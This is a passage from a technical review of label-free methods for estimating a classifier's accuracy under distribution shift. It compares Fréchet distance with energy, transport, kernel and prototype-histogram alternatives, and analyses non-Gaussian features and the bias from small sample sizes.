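Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, ran FD themselves, on a wider range of data. Their estimator, meta-distribution energy (MDE), combines the energies Zᵢ of the N test inputs. The published formula simplifies to

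MDE = log Σ exp(Zᵢ) − (1/N) Σ Zᵢ

Adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, so it measures how much the energies vary within the test set, not how high they are. MDE also depends on the number of test samples, N, and equals log N when all the energies are equal, so the test set and the sets used for fitting should be the same size.

The strongest existing alternative in their tests was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the test set's class-probability matrix. It is high when the classifier is confident and its predictions cover all the classes. With two inputs and two classes, its scaled value is 1 if the classifier confidently puts one input in each class, 0.71 if it confidently puts both in the same class, and 0.5 if it gives each class 50 per cent for both inputs. AC is 100 per cent in the first two cases.

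On corrupted images, FD's average R² was 0.90 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for CIFAR-100, 0.82 for TinyImageNet and 0.89 for ImageNet. MDE's was between 0.96 and 0.98 on all four. Both did worse on MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With BERT and RoBERTa as the models, FD's R² was 0.49 and MDE's was 0.68.

The next table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points on naturally shifted data.

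| Training data | FD | AC | ATC | Agreement | COT | Nuclear norm | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.9 | – | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 11.1 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 8.7 | – | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.5 | – | 10.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| MNLI | 17.0 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 12.4 | – | 8.4 | 5.8 |

FD, AC and ATC were about equally accurate, whereas Guillory and colleagues found that AC clearly beat FD on natural shifts. MDE and the nuclear norm had much smaller errors, although both also used a line fitted on edited images. So such a line can work reasonably well on natural shifts if it uses a well-chosen quantity.

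The absolute errors should be treated with some caution. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network misclassified them, Peng, Zou and colleagues report errors of 18.4 points for FD and 19.1 for AC, while Guillory and colleagues report 71.3 and 47.6. The different networks they used could explain part of this gap, but it is very large.

### What each method needs

| Method | From the training stage | Extra training | Labelled shifted sets |
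|---|---|---|---|
| FD with a line | Mean and covariance of the features | None | Yes |
| AC | Nothing | None | No |
| ATC | Held-out labelled data | None | No |
| Agreement | Training data | A second network | No |
| COT | Class proportions | None | No |
| Dispersion Score | Nothing | None | Yes |
| MDE | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Contrastive accuracy | Training data | The classifier, with a second task | Yes |

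FD requires only the mean and covariance of the training features, which the developer can compute once and store. Both Peng papers object that FD requires the training set at every evaluation, but this objection applies only to someone who has downloaded a classifier without these statistics or the data.

Contrastive accuracy has a more serious restriction, because it can't assess an existing classifier that never learned the second task. Agreement requires training another network in the same way as the original, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

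AC, ATC and COT have an important advantage over FD because they return an accuracy directly. This avoids the errors that come from fitting a line on edits that don't resemble the new data. COT can be slow because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but according to *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), batches of 2,000 inputs are enough for good estimates.

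### Confident errors and changed class proportions

Methods based on confidence fail when a classifier is confidently wrong. Methods based on agreement between networks have a similar weakness. If two networks are each 80 per cent accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the predicted accuracy is 100 per cent.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, trace some of the overconfidence to softmax, the formula that converts logits into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so an error of 2 in a logit multiplies that class's weight by about 7. They replace the exponential with 1 + z + z²/2, which grows more slowly. For a ResNet-18, this worked better than softmax on PACS, where the network's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and worse on Office-Home, where confidence was reliable. Their method uses the network's outputs on the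 unlabelled data to choose between the two formulas.

Radar provides a much more extreme case of confident errors. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested networks that distinguish ships and buoys from clutter, the echoes from the sea. They used 71 hourly recordings from the Chinese coast, made in calm to rough seas. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on the other 70.

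If most of the recordings had low error rates, a simple average would hide poor estimates on the difficult ones. Zang and colleagues therefore grouped the recordings by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. The table shows the resulting mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| DoC | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC | 27.09 | 31.82 |
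| Transport | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Transport with a threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

An invented example shows why the transport method did so much better. Suppose half the training echoes are targets, and a detector labels ten new echoes as clutter, each with 95 per cent confidence. AC predicts an accuracy of 95 per cent. The transport method must match the training proportions, so it labels five echoes as targets, with an error of 0.95 each, and five as clutter, with an error of 0.05 each. The average error is 0.5, so it predicts 50 per cent accuracy, which is correct if five of the echoes are targets.

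AC's predicted error is the transport cost when every input gets the label to which the classifier gives the highest probability. No other labelling has a lower transport cost, so the transport method never predicts a smaller error than AC. Zang and colleagues also prove that the true error rate is at least as large as the mismatch between the predicted and true class proportions, and that the transport estimate is at least half that mismatch. AC has no such lower bound, so it can predict almost no error for a detector that labels everything as clutter.

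Both results depend on the class proportions staying the same. If none of the ten echoes is a target, the detector is right every time, but the transport method still predicts 50 per cent. Zang and colleagues assume that the proportions hardly change and that changes in clutter cause most of the loss in accuracy. This is plausible for recordings made over a few days at one site, but would be a poor assumption for a disease that becomes more common.

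The radar study's transport formula is the same as the one for COT in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023), which also has a version with a threshold. The study is therefore best read as a successful test of an existing idea in a new field. The advantage may not be as large on other data. On naturally shifted ImageNet data, COT's error was 10.6 points, against 12.8 for AC and 11.8 for FD.

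Energy is also sensitive to class proportions. Peng, Zou and colleagues found that MDE was fairly robust when the rarest class had at least 40 per cent as many images as the most common class, but much less accurate when it had 20 per cent or less. They also name adversarial attacks as a weakness.

### Label-free estimation in 2025 and 2026

FD is no longer a serious contender in the main comparisons. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison of twelve estimators in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, even though Deng and Zheng, who developed FD, were both on the team. They describe the link between accuracy and the size of the shift as "often inconsistent" and list the need for training data as another drawback. Their best results came from measures that combine confidence with an even spread of predictions over the classes, such as the nuclear norm and COT.

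*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also omits FD. Its new estimator uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and had an average error of 6.53 points over 18 datasets. COT with a threshold, by then three years old, was almost as accurate, with an average error of 6.72 points. These errors are still too large for many decisions, such as whether a classifier has fallen just below a required accuracy.

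These studies left FD out, so they provide no new measurements of how far behind it is. Researchers still learn rules from shifts of known accuracy. The evaluators in *Learning to Evaluate*, for example, learn from pairs of a known accuracy and a summary of the shift, which can describe either the data distribution or the classifier's confidence. FD is also still used to describe how large a shift is. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) does this with a separate distance for each class. Computing these per-class distances requires labelled test data, so they cannot replace an accuracy estimate.

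Newer methods still depend on assumptions about the cause of the shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users really became less active, and in another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, a performance measure that ranges from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. The transport method in the table matches new inputs to old labelled ones, so it differs from COT.

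| Method | Less active users | Database fault |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Transport of inputs | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Each method did well for one cause, but for the other it did worse than assuming no change. Garg and colleagues' impossibility argument applies here in practice, because both causes lower the recorded activity and someone who sees only the unlabelled records can't tell which is responsible. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline, so that engineers know when a fault has occurred and can reproduce it on labelled data.

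## When the Gaussian approximation breaks down

FD uses only the means and covariances of the features, so it misses any other change in their distribution. Accuracy can fall a lot because of a change that FD misses, and the features of image classifiers are far from Gaussian. The practical effect seems to be smaller than this suggests. In experiments that compared FD-based regression with more detailed summaries of the features, the extra detail removed up to about a third of the overall error on corrupted images.

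### A loss of accuracy at zero distance

Suppose a classifier has a single feature, x, and is trained on two equally common classes, one distributed as N(−2, 1) and the other as N(2, 1). The overall mean of x is 0. Its overall variance is 5, because each class has a variance of 1 and the class centres lie 2 from the overall mean, which adds 2² = 4.

At any x, the upper class's density is e^(4x) times the lower class's, so P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). The classifier predicts class 1 when x is positive. Two test sets keep P(y = 1 | x) unchanged, so each is a pure covariate shift.

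| Data | Mean | Variance | FD from training | Exact squared W2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: two clusters | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| One Gaussian, N(0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 93.9% |
| Points −5, 0 and 5 with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.2 | 60% |

In the last row, 80 per cent of the inputs lie exactly on the decision boundary, where the classifier is right half the time. The rest lie far from it, where the classifier is almost always right. Accuracy is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60 per cent.

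Any rule based on FD must predict the same accuracy for all three datasets. If it predicts the training accuracy, it is wrong by 38 points on the last one. The Gaussian approximation causes this error, because the exact W2 distance is much larger for the harmful shift than for the mild one. In the earlier example of three shifts with the same FD, the exact W2 was also the same for all three, so the error had a different cause.

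Research on image generation contains similar examples. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) compares a Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians. As the four components move apart, with the overall mean and covariance fixed, FD stays at zero. *FLD+* (2024) points out that correcting FD for small samples doesn't help, because the corrected version still assumes normal features. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) shows five distributions with an FD of zero between every pair: a Gaussian, two mixtures, a uniform distribution and a sharply peaked Laplace distribution.

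In practice, a shift that changes the shape of the feature distribution will nearly always change its mean or covariance too. For a network with 2,048 features, the Fréchet distance (FD) would miss a shift entirely only if all 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries stayed the same. The more realistic worry is that FD may reflect only part of a change and give it the wrong weight.

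### Why classifier features are not Gaussian

Many image networks end with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, followed by an average over positions in the image. Their features therefore can't be negative, but a Gaussian always puts some probability below zero. For example, if a value follows N(0, 1) before the ReLU, half of the outputs are exactly zero. The outputs have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of its probability below zero.

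Features also tend to have heavy tails, probably because many of them respond to particular content, such as fur or wheels, and so are near zero for most images and large for a few.

Training causes a third departure from a Gaussian distribution by separating the classes. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so the network can reduce its training loss by moving each class's features in the direction that raises that class's score. This forms a cluster for each class. Even if every cluster were exactly Gaussian, the features as a whole would not be, as in the two-cluster example.

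Luzi and colleagues considered ways to obtain Gaussian features. The values before the ReLU and the averaging may be closer to normal, but Inception-v3 produces 131,072 of them per image. Removing only the ReLU would distort the features. They also note that even if the training features were Gaussian, those of new data might not be, which matters most under distribution shift.

### How far from normal the features are

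Luzi and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3) on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and plotted a histogram of one randomly chosen feature from each network. All four histograms had a spike near zero and no negative values.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a normal distribution. Every feature of every network failed this test at the 1 per cent level. If a set of features is jointly Gaussian, each feature must be Gaussian, so a single failure is enough to rule out a joint Gaussian. With 50,000 images, however, a gap of roughly 0.7 percentage points is enough for a feature to fail, so the failures don't show how large the departures from normality are.

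*TREND* (Lee and Lee, 2021) measured how far Inception features depart from a normal distribution on the same images, using kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger when extreme values are more common. With zeros excluded, the average kurtosis over the 2,048 features was 28.6. A few extreme features raise this average, as the values ranged from 1.3 to 592.2, but the median was still 8.5, far above 3.

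Kurtosis would have distinguished the three datasets in the constructed example, where it is 1.7 for the two clusters, 3 for the single Gaussian and 5 for the three points.

Lee and Lee also simulated two distributions with different shapes and drew 50,000 values from each. The FD between them was only 0.00014. Their alternative measure fits a more flexible curve, cut off at zero, to each feature and compares the curves on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.015. Lee and Lee say this captures the difference well, although it is also close to the bottom of the scale.

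In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) tested combinations of features instead of single ones. They projected the features onto 1,000 random directions, applied D'Agostino's normality test to each projection and averaged the p-values. This is a valid check because any projection of a Gaussian is also Gaussian. They compared Inception with CLIP, the network trained on images and their captions.

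| Images | Mean p-value, Inception | Mean p-value, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.016 |
| Dogs | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.189 |
| Celebrities' faces | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.067 |
| ImageNet | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0.093 |
| Generated images in the style of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.133 |

CLIP's features are much closer to Gaussian, but they are probably not Gaussian either. If they were, the p-values would average about 0.5, but CLIP's averages are all below 0.2. The test is also fairly lenient, because a random projection adds up hundreds of features, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution even when the individual features are far from Gaussian.

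All of these tests pool the classes. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) tested each class separately, using the training data of a DenseNet image classifier. For every feature and class, they computed the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the data fit a normal curve well. The averages were close to 1 for the first layer and the first two blocks, but lower for the penultimate layer, where they concede that normality "sometimes does not hold". FD normally uses the penultimate layer, so separating the classes is not enough to make the features it relies on normal.

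Features can cluster by dataset as well as by class. In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) used a network trained to recognise actions to extract features from 48,501 clips from eleven video datasets. Three tests rejected joint normality for every dataset, and the pooled features clustered by dataset. Training data from several hospitals or cameras could plausibly cluster by source in the same way.

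These studies test the shape of one dataset at a time, but non-Gaussian features do not by themselves make FD wrong. If a shift moves the whole cloud of features, or stretches it along perpendicular axes, FD equals the exact squared W2 whatever the cloud's shape. FD falls short of the squared W2 when the shape itself changes between training and test data, and none of these normality tests measures that change for a classifier under shift.

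### When a fitted line works anyway

The FD method can work without Gaussian features. Its regression needs a stable relation between accuracy and the features' means and covariances, but FD doesn't have to be the true transport distance.

In the two-cluster classifier, for example, suppose blur pulls the clusters towards each other, the variance within each cluster stays at 1, and every image keeps its label.

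| Class centres | FD from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0 | 97.7% |
| ±1.5 | 0.19 | 93.3% |
| ±1 | 0.68 | 84.1% |
| ±0.5 | 1.25 | 69.1% |
| 0 | 1.53 | 50% |

The training features have two peaks, so they are not Gaussian, but accuracy still falls steadily as FD rises. A curve fitted to these five datasets would predict accuracy well for any other amount of the same blur.

If low contrast shrinks every feature by 37 per cent, the variance falls from 5 to 2 and FD is 0.68, the same as for class centres at ±1. Accuracy stays at 97.7 per cent because no feature changes sign, but the curve fitted to blurred data predicts 84.1 per cent. The exact squared W2 would hardly help, since it is 0.68 for the low-contrast images and 0.77 for the blurred ones. The relation between FD and accuracy fails because the two kinds of shift move the features differently relative to the decision boundary.

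Real results show a similar pattern, with the relation most stable across graded edits of the same images. Guillory and colleagues fitted lines on one group of edits, and these predicted well on another group but not on natural shifts. Deng and Zheng's line predicted poorly on the Caltech photographs because of their simple backgrounds. Both failures can be explained without a fault in the Gaussian approximation, although it could have contributed to the errors on natural shifts.

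The Gaussian approximation harms accuracy predictions most when a shift changes the shape of the feature distribution and the data used to fit the predictor contain no similar change. Four alternatives to FD keep more information about that shape.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the features as several Gaussian clusters, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the data. Luzi and colleagues use these mixtures to compare two datasets.

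1. Fit a mixture to the features of each dataset.
2. Compute the FD between every cluster in one mixture and every cluster in the other.
3. Find the cheapest way to turn the cluster shares of one mixture into those of the other, using these FDs as the costs.

In symbols,

MW2² = min Σ γᵢⱼ FDᵢⱼ

where γᵢⱼ is the share of the data that moves from cluster i to cluster j. With one cluster per dataset, this is ordinary FD. For two mixtures, MW2² is never smaller than the exact squared W2, because it considers only pairings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. FD is never larger than the exact squared W2, so the true value lies between the two.

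The range between them can be wide. In the constructed example, the squared distance from either training cluster to N(0, 5) is 2² + (√5 − 1)², so MW2² is about 5.5. For the three points, a fifth of each training cluster moves to the nearer outer point, at a squared distance of 10, and the rest moves to 0, at a squared distance of 5, so MW2² is 6. The mixture distance is therefore well above zero for both shifts but almost the same for each, although accuracy is 93.9 per cent after one and 60 per cent after the other. The exact values of W2² are 0.27 and 3.2.

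The main difficulty for N(0, 5) is that the calculation must move whole clusters and can't split a broad Gaussian into a left and a right half. Fitting two clusters to N(0, 5) instead of one would reduce the distance, so the result depends on the number of clusters. Luzi and colleagues chose this number with a standard statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity, which gave 10 clusters for ResNet-18, 15 for Inception-v3 and 40 for the other two networks. With 20 clusters, fitting them and computing the distance took about 160 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 20 seconds for FD.

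They tested the distance on generated images and on images with changes too slight to see, to which it was less sensitive than FD. Luo and colleagues considered it for video but found it impractical, partly because it needs even more samples than FD. Neither study used it to predict a classifier's accuracy, so evidence on whether it can do so is missing.

### Class-conditional FD

Another option is to compute FD separately for each class and add up the results:

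FD_class = Σ_c FD(S_c, T_c)

Here S_c and T_c are the features of class c in the two datasets. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta et al., 2021) uses this formula, which still treats each class as Gaussian but no longer pools all the classes into a single distribution.

Summing the FD over the two classes works well on the constructed example. The sum is about 0.4 for N(0, 5) and 4 for the three points, so the harmful shift gets a distance about ten times as large. For the three points, each class has a mean of 1 or −1 instead of 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, which gives an FD of 1² + 1² = 2 per class.

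This calculation needs the test labels, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. The classifier's own predictions could replace the labels, but its mistakes would then put inputs in the wrong groups. In an extreme case, a shift could move every input of each class into the other class's cluster, reducing accuracy from 97.7 to 2.3 per cent. FD would be 16 for each class with true labels but zero with predicted labels, because each predicted class would look exactly as it did in training. The Dispersion Score, which also groups inputs by predicted class, failed on adversarial images for much the same reason.

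Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on the training set and used the classifier's accuracy on the labelled images it generated to predict test accuracy. Their test data came from the same distribution as the training data. They used the class-conditional distance to investigate why this worked, not to make the prediction. For 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the generated images were closer to the test set than the training images were.

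This result also implies that FD measured from training images may be above zero even when there is no shift. Training and test features can still differ, presumably because a network fits the images it has seen more tightly. The fitted line can absorb this offset if it is constant. No experiment described here has compared the class-conditional distance with ordinary FD for predicting accuracy under shift.

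### Kernel MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids fitting a distribution at all. It searches a chosen family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two datasets. In the usual version, a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two feature vectors are, defines the family, and the search has an exact solution:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are independent draws from one dataset, and Y and Y′ from the other. The first two terms measure how similar inputs are within each dataset, and the last measures how similar they are across the two. For a rich enough family of functions, which *Deep Manifold Traversal* (2015) calls universal, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

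The Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²) has this property. With a width of s = 1, MMD² in the constructed example is 0.04 for N(0, 5) and 0.54 for the three points, so it separates the mild shift from the harmful one.

However, whether MMD detects a change depends on the kernel. *M3-Score* (2026) describes two MMD measures for generated images: the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses a polynomial kernel, and CMMD, which uses a Gaussian kernel on CLIP features. KID doesn't assume that features are Gaussian, but its usual kernel is cubic, so it compares only averages of products of up to three features. In the constructed example, all three datasets have a mean of 0, a variance of 5 and an average cube of 0, so MMD with a cubic kernel is exactly zero, as FD is, and KID misses the change.

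A Gaussian kernel can also lose its advantage if its width is badly chosen. When s is very large, MMD is nearly proportional to the distance between the two distributions' means and reflects little of their shape. Lee and Lee note that the choice of a suitable kernel is not well studied.

Evidence on kernel MMD as a predictor of accuracy is also missing, since Guillory and colleagues' version of MMD compares only the means.

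The closest comparison addresses a different problem, choosing the best training set for a given test set. In *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network on each of 36 image sets and checked whether sets closer to the test data gave more accurate networks. The sets were six collections in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and 30 edited versions of them. With ResNet-101 features, the average Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.90 for FD, −0.90 for KID and −0.82 for MMD.

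The kernel measures did no better than FD at choosing among training sets. But Tu and colleagues write that all three distances used the mean and covariance of the features, so their MMD may not have been sensitive to the shape of the distribution. That task also involves a different network for each distance, whereas the FD method tests one network on many test sets.

### The bag of prototypes

Tu and colleagues' own method replaces the Gaussian with a histogram, and they tested it directly against FD-based regression. It works as follows.

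1. Group the training features into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places K centres so that each feature vector is close to one of them. The centres are the prototypes.
2. Assign each test image to the prototype nearest to its features.
3. Record the share of images assigned to each prototype. These K shares are the "bag of prototypes".
4. Feed the shares into a small neural network that predicts accuracy, after fitting it on datasets of known accuracy.

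None of these steps requires test labels. Tu and colleagues also express the distance between the training and test histograms as a single number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as their shares differ more.

The number of prototypes limits what the histogram can detect. In the constructed example, two prototypes would lie near −2 and 2. Each would be the closest prototype to half of the training values and half of the values from N(0, 5), so the two histograms would be identical. More prototypes would reveal the extra values near 0. Tu and colleagues found that, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the divergence and accuracy levelled off beyond about 20 prototypes.

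The accuracy test used a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, with the regression fitted on CIFAR-10-C, the standard set of corrupted copies. The baseline was Deng and Zheng's network regression, which uses the mean and covariance as well as FD. The test sets were CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, and copies of each with ten kinds of corruption that CIFAR-10-C doesn't contain, at five strengths. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

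| Test set | FD, mean and covariance | 80 prototypes | 100 prototypes | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.2, strength 1 | 5.88 | 2.46 | 2.85 | 2.25 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.2, strength 4 | 4.91 | 5.84 | 4.03 | 9.01 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.2, all strengths | 5.60 | 4.55 | 3.68 | 5.75 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.1, all strengths | 5.67 | 4.40 | 3.81 | 5.98 |

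On the corrupted sets, the histogram reduced the overall error by about a fifth with 80 prototypes and by about a third with 100. This is the most direct evidence that dropping the Gaussian form can improve accuracy prediction. But the gain is fairly modest and depends on the codebook. On corrupted CIFAR-10.2, changing from the FD regression to 80 prototypes reduced the error by 1.1 points, and changing from 80 prototypes to 100 reduced it by another 0.9. With 80 prototypes, the histogram was also less accurate than the FD regression at strength 4.

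The differences on the two uncorrupted sets are too small to mean much. Each set has about 2,000 images, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, which is larger than any error in the first two rows.

The comparison may also have put the FD regression at a disadvantage. CIFAR-10-C contains fewer than a hundred datasets, while the recommended number in the code for Deng and Zheng's network is more than 2,000. For a ResNet-44, which has 64 features, that network takes 129 inputs, compared with 80 or 100 for the histogram. Its error of almost 6 points on the mildest corruptions, which is larger than its error at strength 4, could be partly due to a poor fit. Tu and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a larger meta-dataset or with a straight line in FD, so it's hard to separate the effect of the Gaussian summary from that of the regression.

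In Sun and colleagues' retest, a more detailed summary of the features reduced the error by 8 to 27 per cent on the three groups of test sets where FD did worst. Both experiments suggest that the lost information about the shape of the feature distribution accounts for some of the error, but less than half.

A better summary might also make the fitted relation more stable across kinds of shift. Tu and colleagues plotted the Jensen–Shannon divergence against accuracy for an Inception-V4 network on corrupted ImageNet images, then added the three versions of ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. All four natural sets followed the same trend as the corrupted ones. Lines fitted to FD on edited images had predicted accuracy poorly on a group that included these four sets. But the plot covers only one network, and Tu and colleagues report neither prediction errors nor FD values for it, so the better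 result could be due to the network rather than the histogram.

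## Effects of sample size, feature choice and class proportions

Having few samples can make a test set's FD large even when the set comes from the same distribution as the training data. FD also depends on which network supplies the features and on the mix of classes in the test set. All three can change the accuracy that a fitted line predicts even when the classifier's actual accuracy stays the same.

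### Why a small sample has a positive FD

Suppose the features are d independent Gaussians with variance 1, we know the training mean and covariance exactly, and the test set contains n items from the same distribution. The true FD is zero, but the estimate is positive because the test set's mean and covariance differ from the true ones by chance, and a squared distance counts every difference as positive.

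The average of n values with variance 1 has a variance of 1/n, so each of the d features adds 1/n to the mean term on average, for a total of d/n.

The covariance term takes a few more steps.

1. The training covariance is the identity matrix I, so the term is Tr(I + S − 2S^(1/2)), where S is the test covariance. If S has eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d, this equals Σ(1 − √sᵢ)².
2. When n is much larger than d, every eigenvalue is close to 1. Write sᵢ = 1 + eᵢ. Then √sᵢ ≈ 1 + eᵢ/2, and each term of the sum is about eᵢ²/4.
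3. The sum of the eᵢ² equals the sum of the squared entries of S − I.
4. The d diagonal entries of S − I have an average square of 2/(n − 1), and the d(d − 1) other entries have an average square of 1/(n − 1). Together they come to d(d + 1)/(n − 1).
5. Dividing by 4 gives d(d + 1)/(4(n − 1)).

For large n, the expected FD without any shift is therefore roughly

d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n)

The second term dominates, so doubling the number of features requires about four times as many test items to keep the bias the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the bias can grow as fast as d²/n for Gaussian features.

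The table applies the formula to some common feature counts.

| Features | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (ResNet-44) | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 512 (ResNet-18) | 66 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 2,048 (ResNet-50) | over 1,049 | 105 | 21 |

The approximation gets worse as n approaches d, because the eigenvalues are no longer close to 1. With 512 features and 1,000 items, the terms it leaves out raise the expected FD from 66 to about 71. When n equals d, the covariance term is about 0.30d, while the approximation gives 0.25d.

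When n is at most d, the test covariance loses full rank. It has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so the test features have no variance in the remaining directions, and each of these adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to FD. With 2,048 features and 1,000 images there are at least 1,049 such directions, which explains the entry in the table. The formula for FD still returns a number, but a reader can't tell from that number that most of it comes from having too few images.

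Real features are correlated and have unequal variances, which usually makes the bias smaller. According to Chen and colleagues' expansion, two directions with variances λᵢ and λⱼ together add about λᵢλⱼ/((λᵢ + λⱼ)(n − 1)), so a direction with little variance adds little. If only 50 of the 512 directions had a variance of 1 and the rest had almost none, the bias at n = 1,000 would be about 0.7 instead of 66. The bias therefore needs to be measured for each classifier.

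The training set is also finite, and its sampling error adds to FD in the same way. This matters less because every comparison uses the same training statistics, and the fitted line's intercept can account for a constant offset.

### The effect on predicted accuracy

When the test set is smaller than the sample sets used to fit the line, the predicted accuracy is too low. As an invented example, suppose a classifier has 512 features like those above, and the line fitted on sample sets of 10,000 images is accuracy = 95 − 0.2 × FD. For 10,000 new images without any shift, FD is about 6.6 and the line predicts 93.7 per cent, which we assume is correct. For 1,000 images from the same source, FD is about 66 and the line predicts 81.8 per cent. The classifier is equally accurate on both sets, so the second prediction is about 12 points too low. A line fitted on small sets predicts too high an accuracy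 for a large one.

The bias matters less when the shifts are large, which may be why the error of Deng and Zheng's linear regression hardly changed with the size of their sample sets.

Using the same n everywhere removes most of the problem, but the bias also depends on the covariance of the test features. If blurring reduces every feature's variance to a quarter of its original value, the covariance part of the bias halves, from about 66 to 33 at n = 1,000. A line fitted on sets of that size can account for this if the test set has a similar covariance to the sample sets at the same FD.

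### Correcting the bias

Most research on this bias concerns the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for image generators. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) showed that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size. It also gave an example with 2,048 exactly Gaussian features in which FID consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

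The standard correction for sample size comes from *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019). The paper found that FID rises almost linearly with 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, but that the slope differs between generators. Two generators with the same architecture swapped rank as N changed. The correction computes 15 FIDs on subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000 images, fits a line to them against 1/N, and extrapolates to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. As a check, Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were close.

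Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias, because the scores are too high by a similar amount each time. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, Chong and Forsyth's five generators had average FIDs between 4.33 and 14.61, with standard deviations of only about 0.04 to 0.06.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, report the size of the effect on real features. They scored one face generator and one cat generator, using equal numbers of real and generated images. The last column gives the result of a simple version of the correction, which extends the line through the two larger samples to 1/N = 0.

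| Images | 5,000 of each | 10,000 of each | 50,000 of each | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 11.65 | 8.31 | 5.30 | 4.55 |
| Cats | 17.38 | 12.42 | 8.25 | 7.21 |

By this estimate, more than half of the FID at 5,000 images is bias for both generators.

Linear extrapolation can fail when the number of features is large. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 Gaussian features with a true FD of 5 and drew 100,000 samples. The ordinary estimate averaged 37.9, which is 32.9 too high. The formula above, adjusted for their variances of about one half, gives a bias of 32.7. The linear extrapolation averaged −9.1, although a squared distance cannot be negative. Its smallest subsets had 5,000 samples, as many as there were features, and at that size the bias is not linear in 1/N. Adding higher powers of 1/N to the fit brought the average to 4.8. A new estimator that removes the bias term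 by term averaged 4.9.

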